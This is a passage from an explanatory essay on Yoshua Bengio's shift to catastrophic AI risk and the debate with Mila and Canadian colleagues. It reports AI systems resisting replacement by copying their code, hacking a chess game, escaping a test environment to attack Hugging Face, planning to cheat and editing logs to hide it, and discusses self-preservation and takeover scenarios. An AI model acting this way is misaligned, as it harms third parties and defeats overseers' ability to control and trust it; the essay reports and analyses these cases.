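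Programmes like these can easily count attendance, but it is much harder to know whether a judge or an engineer did anything differently afterwards.

### A fairness paper, step by step

Golnoosh Farnadi, a McGill professor who worked on both UN books, leads Equal Lab, which studies algorithmic bias in fields such as health care and finance. *A Unifying Framework for Fairness-Aware Influence Maximization* (2020), which she wrote with colleagues, is an example of more mathematical fairness research. It addresses influence maximization, the problem of choosing a few people in a social network so that a message reaches as many others as possible.

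Suppose a clinic wants word of a free screening programme to spread through a community of 80 French speakers and 20 Spanish speakers, and can afford to brief two people. It estimates the results of two plans:

| Plan | French speakers reached | Spanish speakers reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief two French speakers | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50 |
| Brief one of each | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 42 |

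An ordinary algorithm would pick the first plan because it reaches more people, even though nearly all the Spanish speakers miss out.

There are several ways to define a fair result here, and earlier researchers had designed a separate algorithm for each. Farnadi and colleagues found a common form for them. In the clinic's case, let *x* be 1 for each person it briefs and 0 for everyone else, and let *y* be 1 for each person the message reaches and 0 for everyone else. Leaving aside the equations that describe how the message spreads, the clinic's problem is:

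Maximise the sum of all *y*

with the sum of all *x* no greater than 2

A definition of fairness can then be one more line. If the clinic decides that the message must reach at least 40% of the Spanish speakers, it adds:

sum of *y* for Spanish speakers ≥ 0.4 × 20 = 8

The first plan breaks the rule by reaching only 2 Spanish speakers, while the second satisfies it by reaching 10. Alternatively, the clinic can change what it maximises, for instance to the percentage reached in whichever group does worse. That percentage is 10% under the first plan and 40% under the second, so the second is again the better plan.

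Mathematicians call this an integer program, and standard software can solve it by ruling out whole groups of choices that cannot beat the best one found so far. Someone who prefers another definition of fairness can change a line or two and run the same software. In experiments, Farnadi and colleagues found that their framework was competitive with existing algorithms despite this flexibility. But the clinic would still have to choose a definition of fairness and accept that a fairer plan reaches eight fewer people.

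### Did any of this work deal with loss of control?

Much of the programme dealt with harm, often measurable, to identifiable people: women, trafficking survivors and the residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood. In the better projects, researchers asked the people affected what would help. They could not have asked the victims of a future catastrophe, so a team that valued consultation had good reason to work on other problems.

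None of the applied projects or courses that Mila listed in April 2024 was about loss of control. Koseki and colleagues came closest, with a page on "misalignment between AI and human values". In debates about catastrophic risk, misalignment usually refers to a capable system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Koseki and colleagues were more concerned with which values to build into a system and how, and their main example was rival definitions of fairness. They also discussed a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 because its developers had not trained it to respond to people crossing at unmarked places, not because it resisted correction.

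When UN-Habitat introduced the guide, it warned of "even catastrophic" effects from AI used without proper governance or regard for human rights. The UNESCO book has a chapter on autonomous weapons and deepfakes, which could do harm on a very large scale. None of its 18 chapter titles mentions people losing control of AI.

The same gap appears in research by Mila members on harm in general. *Sociotechnical Harms* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors included AJung Moon, reviewed 172 pieces of computing research and sorted the harms into five kinds: demeaning portrayals of a group, unfair shares of resources or opportunities, worse service for some users, harm between individuals, and damage to society as a whole. Loss of control has no category of its own and would have to go under damage to society, which is very broad.

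Mila's current page on responsible AI is broader. Mila mentions research on "aligning and controlling AI systems" there and lists *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Bengio, Hinton and others warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". That paper came out of Bengio's new concern with catastrophic risk, not AI for Humanity's projects.

### Bengio's own part

In about 2019, Mila credited "the laboratory founded by Yoshua Bengio" with Biasly and with projects on agriculture, climate change and disaster management, the last with the Red Cross. Bengio himself did not co-write the Biasly paper or the guide for cities. He was more directly involved in some of the climate work, and co-wrote *ClimateGAN* (2021), about a system that Mila researchers built to show people what familiar streets would look like under floodwater.

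Bengio wrote a chapter for the UNESCO book on how to encourage socially beneficial AI. His four co-authors included Allison Cohen, who managed Biasly, and Benjamin Prud'homme, who ran AI for Humanity. Mila launched the book on 20 March 2023, according to AIwire's *Mila and UNESCO Join Forces to Emphasize Urgent Need for Better AI* (2023), with a discussion between Bengio and Kate Crawford, a scholar who had contributed an extract from her book *The Atlas of AI*. Bengio, Mila's director, was still taking part in the responsible-AI programme and publicly supporting it that month.

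## Why did Yoshua Bengio turn to catastrophic risk in 2023?

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. By the end of July he had signed a statement about human extinction, debated the subject publicly in Toronto and testified about it to the US Senate. He had known some of the main arguments since at least 2019, but at the time he thought the danger was too distant to affect his own work.

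### What he believed before ChatGPT

In 2019 LeCun shared an opinion piece online telling people not to fear the Terminator, and several well-known researchers argued about it in public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even with no survival instinct, as would an agent told to keep an online service running at all costs. Agents with very different final goals tend to share intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

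Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, according to a copy of the exchange at Parlons Futur. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an archive of the discussion, thanks Bengio for "great facilitation". So he knew a central part of his later case four years before he made it, and thought it deserved an answer.

Bengio also read Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it came out. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post of 12 August 2023, he wrote that he had understood the book's argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally". He recalled still expecting AI to do more good than harm, with adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. His 2018 essay on the Montreal Declaration proposed similar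 remedies, so his memory of this period seems accurate.

In the August post, Bengio also explains why he had set the danger aside. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, and he continued his own research.

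Bengio was already uneasy before 2023 about who controlled AI. In 2017, he called for the breakup of Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft (Patriquin, 2023, *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*).

### From ChatGPT to the Senate

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He took the ones he found as a sign that the program was still far from "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes did. Then GPT-4 came out and reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and more or better training rather than any new principle.

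Bengio also had evidence from his own research. For over two years he had been working on a way to train large networks that might give them the reasoning ability they lacked. If existing methods had come this far, and he could see a possible way to add reasoning, human-level AI might be only years away. That was a good reason for him to change his mind, though outsiders could not easily check it.

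The March letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, and asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 people in technology signed it. Bengio's August account of his reasons began with misuse. He argued that language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and that someone with little skill or money could adapt one for malicious purposes. In April he told Patriquin that wars and genocides "have been started with much less technological help". He also said he knew of no company that had paused.

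Bengio soon put more emphasis on loss of control. In May he warned of a danger to democracy and "the very nature of truth", and said people might lose control of more advanced AI within the decade, as Bove (2023) reported in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens*. The same month, he and Hinton were the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

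The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people could sign it for very different reasons. Karina Vold, a philosopher who signed it, told Global News that it was "much more likely that everything's going to be fine" (Mannie, 2023). Bengio's signature therefore shows that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but not how likely he thought it was.

On 22 June he took part in a Munk debate, part of a public series in Toronto, on whether AI poses an existential threat. He and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. At the end Bengio said, "I think I am going to reorient my research", according to iNFOnews.ca's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*. He would work either on safety or on applications that posed little danger, such as healthcare and the environment. This commitment to change his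 own work went further than signing letters, which had taken him little time.

In July, Bengio asked a US Senate subcommittee for regulation and public investment in research. He later published a revised transcript that covers misuse as well as deliberate or accidental loss of control. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* appeared in October, with Bengio and Hinton as its first two authors. It was an early version of the 2024 paper that Mila now lists under responsible AI.

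His estimates of how soon all this might happen varied, partly because they were about different things.

| When he said it | What he was estimating | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, recalling his earlier view | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years | Bengio |
| By mid-April 2023 | AI "as destructive as nuclear bombs" | As little as two years | Patriquin |
| June 2023 | AI that can reason through any task a human can | A few years to a few decades | Mannie |
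| June 2023 | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence | Bengio |
| August 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | Bengio |

Bengio said that his new upper estimate of how long human-level AI would likely take was the same as his old lower estimate. His exact percentages deserve less weight than this shift, because he gave the same range for human-level and superhuman AI, and he wrote in August that nobody had a mathematical model that could settle such questions.

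### The argument about rogue AI

Bengio set out his reasoning on 22 May 2023 in a blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, and answered objections in his FAQ a month later. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". He said no such system existed yet.

The argument starts from the idea that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence must be possible in a machine. Rejecting this requires believing that intelligence needs a supernatural ingredient or depends on what the thinker is made of. Most scientists accept the premise, but it is partly a philosophical assumption, and it doesn't help predict when anyone will build such a machine.

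Next, Bengio argued that a computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because computers can copy themselves and pool what each copy learns. He put the rate of human speech at 39 bits per second. Suppose one computer has trained a model with a billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits. Reading them all out at the speed of speech would take:

16,000,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 410 million seconds, or about 13 years

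A network connection carrying a billion bits per second would do it in 16 seconds. This part of the argument was empirical, since engineers already trained large networks by spreading the work over many machines and combining the results. The claim that faster sharing would make AI better than people at nearly everything was conjecture. Bengio himself pointed out that evolution had given brains some learning tricks that AI lacked.

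A system like this would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals, whether through malice or by mistake. Bengio's example of malice was a "genocidal human" who tells the system to destroy humanity. Nuclear weapons need huge amounts of money and expertise, but the recipe for a rogue AI might spread like any other software. Users had found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within months, which gave him some evidence that safeguards would not stop such a person.

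As an example of a mistake, Bengio described an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of the human population, because people are the main obstacle and nobody explained clearly enough what counted as harm. He compared this with how society directs companies. Society wants useful goods and services, but the instruction it gives companies is closer to "maximise profit while respecting laws", so some of them pollute and pay the fine, or lobby to change the law. He thought a more powerful system would find more loopholes. By 2023, researchers had already seen AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards, but the catastrophic version was an extrapolation, and Bengio wrote that the severity of the harm "remains unknown".

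Self-preservation was the most theoretical step. In the FAQ, Bengio used Russell's reasoning that survival, power and knowledge help with almost any goal, so an AI might pursue them without being asked. This is convincing for an ideal planner that considers every way to reach its goal, but in 2023 it was a conjecture that real AI systems, which are produced by training, would behave like one. If they did, switching them off might be difficult, because software is easy to copy and some people would depend on the service or profit from it.

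Bengio's formal claims were only about what could happen. He imagined a critic objecting that a rogue AI could be built but might never be, and replied, "This is true". He then argued that competition made building one more likely, since companies and armies would choose the more autonomous system if it performed better.

The FAQ invites readers to put their own numbers on the danger by estimating four probabilities:

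- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately give one a catastrophic goal.
- *C*: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will protect us.

The rough risk of catastrophe is then:

*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*)

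The part in square brackets is the chance of at least one of *B* and *C*, treating them as independent. Someone who puts *A* at 50%, *B* at 50%, *C* at 60% and *D* at 80% gets:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8%

If the same person had 99% confidence in our defences, their risk estimate would fall to 0.4%. So two people could agree about everything Bengio wrote on intelligence and goals, and still have risk estimates that differ twentyfold because they disagree about defence.

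The 2023 case is probably weakest on whether a rogue AI would win. It would face people who had powerful AI systems of their own, so being smarter than unaided humans would not guarantee victory. Bengio agreed that AI could help with defence, but he thought the defenders would first need systems they could trust. He worried most about a sudden improvement that put one system far ahead of the others. He thought society would have a better chance to adapt if progress were gradual.

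As a technical remedy, Bengio proposed building AI that explains the world but has no goals, an idea that later became LawZero's Scientist AI. As a first political step, he suggested banning autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4.

### "Lost"

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In his August post, Bengio denied ever saying so, to the BBC or anyone else. He had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities on the idea that their work was good for society. He explained that he had been deciding whether trying to close the gap between current AI and human intelligence still fitted his values.

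He thought feelings like this helped to explain why he had avoided thinking about the risk earlier, and why other researchers still did. If AI could be catastrophic, the people who built it would have to question the worth of their own work, and it was more comfortable to accept a reassuring argument. He wrote about his 20-month-old grandson and admitted that on some days he wished he could dismiss these thoughts.

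This is a believable account of how someone avoids a conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is true, since a researcher could dismiss the risk for selfish reasons and still be right. Bengio wrote that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking too. His case for action depended on the idea that people making decisions may need to take precautions before the evidence is complete, even though scientists should avoid claims they can't support. He gave an example from 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi thought the cautious thing was to play down the 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while fellow physicist Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and prepare for it.

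### The case in September 2026

By 2025 Bengio had experiments to cite. In *How to Make AI Safe* (2025), he described a model that learned that it was due to be replaced and copied its code onto the computer where the new version would run. He also described a study in which models that were losing at chess hacked the computer to win. He acknowledged that these examples came from "controlled settings" and had done no major damage.

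In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack came from. *'Oh my god!': 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports that 1,206 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages in a week and planned how to cheat on their tasks. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face to look for information, and agents tried to edit their activity logs to hide what had happened.

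Bengio responded on 11 September with a blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He traced such behaviour to the way companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, which includes people pursuing goals, protecting themselves and deceiving others. Developers then reward it for getting right answers, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. The trained model behaves as if it were still seeking rewards, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to get them, including ways its developers did not want. Bengio stressed that words like "seek" were shorthand and that his argument did not require AI to be conscious.

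In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents attacked a company although nobody had told them to. This is strong evidence for one conjecture from 2023, that AI systems given an ordinary goal can adopt harmful means. The incident also gives some support to the idea that AI systems can gain by pooling information, although the agents did this by sending messages rather than merging what they had learned in training.

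The evidence on self-preservation is weaker. The agents were cheating on a test, and they could have hidden their tracks without any general tendency to protect themselves. In his post Bengio wrote only that a form of self-preservation "may" explain some behaviour, such as the reactions of models facing replacement. He also suggested that imitating human writing, in which survival is a common theme, could reinforce it. If imitation is the main cause, developers might reduce the problem by changing the training data. If the main cause is the one Russell described, the problem should get worse as models become better planners. Experiments in which a model resists replacement do not by themselves show which cause is the main one.

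The incident also fell short of a full loss of control. The agents acted against their developers' wishes, but the attack ended and its immediate consequences were limited. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio called it a "real-world preview" of losing control, which seems about right, since it showed how such an event could begin but not that one would end in catastrophe.

Smaller incidents seem to be becoming more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation whose work Bengio cites, collected users' reports on X of AI systems lying or disobeying commands. Common Dreams reported that the rate had risen nearly fivefold since the previous October. Part of that rise could be because more people were using agents and knew what to look for.

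The evidence persuaded some people who had been waiting for it. Joshua Gans, an economist who had opposed using hypothetical scenarios as grounds for slowing AI down, wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that the Hugging Face investigation meant it was time to change his mind.

Bengio's public case now depends less on superintelligence than it did in 2023. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he described the central threat as agents that could get past any company's cybersecurity. He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and said shutting down a banking system would still be very serious. An attack on banks would not require an AI that is better than people at everything, so this argument relies on fewer of the conjectures from 2023.

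### Did he give up his concern for present harms?

Some critics feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from discrimination and other current injustices. In his FAQ on catastrophic AI risks, Bengio called this "a very important point" but answered, "I do not think that it is an either/or choice". He asked whether people should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change was already causing droughts.

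He also claimed that talk of existential risk had sped up the political discussion of AI rules, and that this did more to help people facing current harms than any previous attempt. As evidence, he cited recent declarations by the American president and the British prime minister. But these declarations fell far short of protection, and the Canadian bill that might have provided some later stalled.

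Bengio's technical argument was that both kinds of harm are alignment problems. A hiring model that discriminates and an agent that hacks a company are both doing something society does not want. He expected the two to share regulators, audits and tests. They could well share regulators, but their tests have less in common. An auditor can find unequal interview rates in a company's records, while a test for loss of control has to put an agent in a situation where it could misbehave.

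Some of his older social concerns became part of the new argument. In the rogue AI post, Bengio called for less inequality and for mental health care across the world, partly to reduce the number of people angry or ill enough to use AI for mass murder. He rejected constant surveillance as a solution because it would destroy democracy. He was evidently still discussing his ideas with people from the responsible-AI side, whether or not they agreed with him. He thanked Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who had led the writing of the Montreal Declaration, and Catherine Régis, an editor of Mila's book with UNESCO, among others, for comments on the draft.

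By June 2023 Bengio had departed from the Declaration's call for open AI research. He wanted to consider withholding the code and trained parameters of the most powerful general systems, and preferred to leave such systems to neutral international organisations.

In 2026 Bengio was still writing about present harms, but as examples of the larger problem. The first misbehaviour he discussed in his September post was flattery, which training encourages because people often give higher ratings to answers they want to hear. He warned that a chatbot could amplify a user's false beliefs or raw emotions, sometimes with tragic results.

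Bengio remained concerned about present harms, but they became less prominent in his research plans. In August 2023, he listed work on bias and discrimination among his projects of the previous decade. When he told the Munk audience what he would do next, he named healthcare, the environment and safety, but did not mention fairness.

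## How did his colleagues in Montreal and Canada respond?

Bengio told the science writer Susan D'Agostino in *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) that the most frequent reaction at Mila to his focus on future risks came from people worried about discrimination and human rights. They feared that talk of these risks, which sounded like science fiction, would distract from injustices that were already happening, such as the concentration of power and the lack of a voice for minorities and for people in other countries who live with AI's effects.

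Bengio's own summary gives no names or numbers, so it doesn't show how many of Mila's professors felt this way. He told Maclean's that the hardest thing for him psychologically was "having unproductive debates with colleagues who are my friends". Some colleagues also put their objections in writing, which makes them easier to assess.

### A panel at Mila

On 14 August 2023, Mila hosted a panel on the risks of AI at Bengio's initiative. Most of the speakers gave written answers in *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024), from Mila, Obvia and IVADO, a research consortium led by the Université de Montréal. Golnoosh Farnadi, the fairness researcher, sat on the panel but was not available for the written version.

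Jocelyn Maclure, a McGill philosopher who then chaired Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology, disagreed with Bengio most directly. He wanted binding rules for existing AI but saw no sign that an uncontrollable superintelligence was imminent or even likely. Human thought involves desires, emotions and intuitions as well as reasoning, and some cognitive scientists think it depends on having a body and acting in the world. Maclure thought some properties of intelligence might require living cells, in which case a robot body would not be enough.

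Bengio answered that nothing in neuroscience or AI suggested that human intelligence was the highest possible. He added that a machine's intelligence could be very different from ours but would have limits too, because many problems can't be solved with limited computing power.

Maclure's argument gives better reason to doubt that a machine could think like a person than to doubt that one could be dangerous. An AI agent has to be good at hacking to break into a company's computers, but it may not need emotions or a will of its own.

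Caroline Lequesne, a law professor at Université Côte d'Azur in France, accepted that the darkest scenarios were possible, even probable. But she warned against "the sacrifice of the present in the name of a hypothetical future" and said leaders had to act urgently on harms such as pornographic deepfakes. Sonja Solomun, of McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, was most concerned that a handful of companies were making decisions for billions of people. She also thought reducing harm was too modest an aim, and that the public should first decide where in society AI systems belong.

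Bengio agreed with much of this. He said his three main worries were misuse, loss of control and excessive concentration of power, in which he included documented human rights violations. The organisers concluded that the speakers largely agreed about democracy and human rights but disagreed about how plausible loss of control was and how much priority it deserved. They attributed the disagreement partly to different views of what AI can do and what human intelligence is.

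### How one species wipes out another

A month earlier, three Mila professors and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, had replied to the warnings at greater length in the magazine Noema, defending work on present harms. The professors mostly worked on other subjects. Blake Richards works on computer science and neuroscience, Guillaume Lajoie on mathematics, and Dhanya Sridhar on computer science. None of the three was on Mila's responsible-AI staff, and they later said that they were not ethicists, though they sympathised with ethicists in many ways.

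In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked what would have to happen for a superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity. They rejected the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

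They argued that when one species causes another's extinction, it does so in one of three ways, none of which applied to AI in 2023.

| Cause of extinction | Why it did not apply | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for resources | People supply AI's energy, chips and buildings, so AI needs people | Full automation of mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories |
| Hunting and over-consumption | AI cannot physically hunt people | AI gets autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction |
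| Damage to the environment | AI's emissions are tiny compared with those of construction and transport | People choose to build far more AI infrastructure without clean power |

Richards and colleagues called the changes in the last column "checkpoints", steps that people would notice and could stop. They thought the world should wait for signs of these changes before treating extinction by AI as a global priority.

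The argument about resources is the strongest. An AI that killed the people who run power stations would soon have no electricity, and robots that could replace those people were a long way off. But depending on people wouldn't by itself give an AI a reason to leave them in charge, so they could lose control of their future for good while still working in the power stations.

Past extinctions are also an uncertain guide to future ones, since no species before ours could design a virus. Bengio's example of a "genocidal human" with a powerful AI system does not depend on a government handing over its weapons. A checkpoint protects people only if they notice it and agree to stop there, which is hard when companies and armies are competing.

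Richards and colleagues considered whether an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons for it. They recommended preparing for this by tackling existing manipulation, much as companies train their staff to recognise fraudulent emails. That would probably help whichever side is right about extinction.

### A limited amount of attention

In the other half of the essay, Richards and colleagues argued that a danger as dramatic as extinction would take attention and money from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They reasoned that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention.

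They said, for example, that a government that feared a rogue AI might restrict the open release of models, which could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They also said that a researcher who had to fill in a questionnaire about existential risk might spend less time checking whether a model reinforced social biases.

They also claimed that the effect ran in only one direction, so attention to known harms would not hinder work on existential risk. This is hard to reconcile with their premise that attention is finite, since a researcher who spends the year on biased mortgage decisions is not spending it on loss of control. They could reply that solving present problems also helps with future ones, but, as they acknowledged, some safety research has present benefits too.

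The essay compares the case for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Joëlle Pineau, a Mila member who led AI research at Meta at the time, had made a similar point a month before. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), Will Douglas Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, she called the conversation "unhinged" and said that people worried about existential risk had in effect "put an infinite cost on that outcome". She said this "takes the oxygen out of the room". An infinite cost multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no other problem could compete.

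She was right that nobody can have a sensible discussion about priorities on those terms. But the argument for taking extinction seriously doesn't need an infinite cost. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction gives an expected loss of:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million deaths

If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight deaths. A large research effort is justified at the first figure but not at the second, so most of the disagreement is about the probability.

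Neither side had a good way to measure the risk. Obsolete cites a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Sridhar did not think adding up researchers' guesses produced reliable data. Richards compared it to asking palaeontologists to vote on the colour of an extinct dinosaur, which would produce a precise answer but no new knowledge about dinosaurs. The objection to the 5% figure is fair, but it also weakens the claim by Richards and colleagues that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely".

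Both sides also had awkward connections. Pineau and LeCun suspected that some people talked about extinction to influence legislation, but Pineau and Agüera y Arcas worked for companies that it would regulate.

### What the Mila critics accepted

In September 2023 the three Mila researchers explained their position to Olivier Coutu, who wanted people working on AI safety to understand it. *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (Coutu, 2023) reports that they did not deny the risk or oppose research on it. Richards was happy for researchers to study it, hold conferences and even have their own funding bodies. He objected to calling it a "global priority", which suggested to him that every government should contribute huge sums and every researcher should have to think about it. He would have supported the one-sentence statement on extinction if it had only asked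 researchers to consider the risk.

Lajoie complained that when he said extinction was unlikely, people would bring up other terrible things AI could do, as if he had denied those too. The three preferred the term "rogue AI takeover" to make clear which scenario they meant.

Richards also argued that a politician who heard a long list of dangers would remember only a few, and that extinction would always be one of them, displacing, for example, a warning not to use biased models in mortgage calculations. Sridhar worried that the open letters would draw people and funding from a broad field that included ethics to a narrower, more mathematical one.

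Coutu asked why they did not object in the same way to people who worry about future climate change. Richards replied that AI researchers were roughly where climate scientists had been in the 1970s, before the data were clear. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence became as good as what climate scientists had at the turn of the millennium. The three also proposed policies that both sides could support: audits of AI systems, a requirement that systems be interpretable, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Bengio had opposed such weapons for years, and at the Mila panel he called for mandatory audits, so he and his critics were closer on policy than the word "illusion" in the essay's title suggests.

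### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about existential risk displaces concern about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten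 years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

These are the effects of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines:

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
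| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means the result could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should contain clear falls. The only fall is in the impact of immediate harm. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but was less than half a point on a ten-point scale and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger sample. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

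This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about discrimination or job losses. It is weaker evidence against what Richards told Coutu. The participants saw a few headlines once, answered straight away and could rate every danger highly, whereas he was talking about politicians who have room for only a few items on their agendas. The experiments also measured public concern, not research funding or doctoral students' choice of subject. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

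The evidence from governments at the time was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, privacy and job losses, despite months of headlines about extinction. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The summit looks more like the crowding-out Richards feared, although international summits may simply suit problems that cross borders.

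Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best. This should reassure anyone who thinks talk of extinction will draw attention away from other risks, but it is a problem for Bengio's claim that such talk helps to get protection against present harms.

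### Objections from the rest of Canada

Richard Sutton, who works in Edmonton and is often named with Bengio and Hinton as one of Canada's AI pioneers, refused when Bengio asked him to sign the letter calling for a pause. He had read several well-known books on AI risk and found their scenarios implausible. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) quotes him as saying "I look for it, and I do not see an argument" and reports that he was extremely disappointed in Bengio and Hinton. Sutton went too far in saying there was no argument, because Bengio had published a step-by-step one that May, though Sutton could reasonably reject some of its steps.

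Brownell's article focused mainly on funding. The organisations behind the pause letter and the extinction statement had both received grants from Open Philanthropy, an American funder connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Bengio said he was not affiliated with either organisation and did not consider himself an effective altruist. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the abundance of such funding had probably influenced some junior academics' choice of field, a diversion that surveys of newspaper readers would not detect.

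Business leaders objected for different reasons. In June 2023 Nicole Janssen, who co-leads the Edmonton AI company AltaML, called the extinction statement "outlandish" in an interview for *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023). She wanted AI regulation, but thought that fear distracted from making AI safe. Mike Murchison, chief executive of the chatbot company Ada, wanted AI policy to focus on productivity as well as safety. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Toronto AI company Cohere, argued that an AI takeover would require people to give AI access to nearly all of society's most sensitive systems, which he called "virtually unthinkable".

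Janssen also attended a meeting that month between AI leaders, including Bengio and Hinton, and Canada's deputy prime minister, Chrystia Freeland. She came away thinking that the two sides were "very closely aligned" and were looking at the same issue from different angles.

By December 2025 Janssen, who sits with Bengio on the federal government's AI advisory council, was blaming him and Hinton for economic damage. She told Patriquin (2025), in *They say Canada’s AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, that frightening predictions had left Canadians knowing too little about AI, which had made businesses slow to adopt it. Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, respected both men's commitment but worried, in much the same words as Pineau, about how much "oxygen" they took up. She suggested that others might need to lead on other aspects of innovation.

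Patriquin cited a survey by the accounting firm KPMG that ranked Canada behind all but a handful of countries in AI training and literacy. The survey suggests that Canada has a problem, but it doesn't show that Bengio caused it, and Patriquin himself wrote "coincidence or not". Bengio's warnings made news around the world. They may have carried more weight in Canada, but anyone blaming them for a Canadian lag would need to show that they did, and rule out more ordinary explanations such as low business investment or poor training. By Patriquin's figures, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million users a month in early 2023 to 800 million a week in October 2025, so the warnings evidently did not put off most of the world.

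Patriquin's criticism of Bengio's predictions was fairer. In April 2023 Bengio had said that chatbots could become as destructive as nuclear bombs in as little as two years, and by December 2025 they had not. Two years was the earliest he thought possible, not his best guess, but listeners were likely to remember it.

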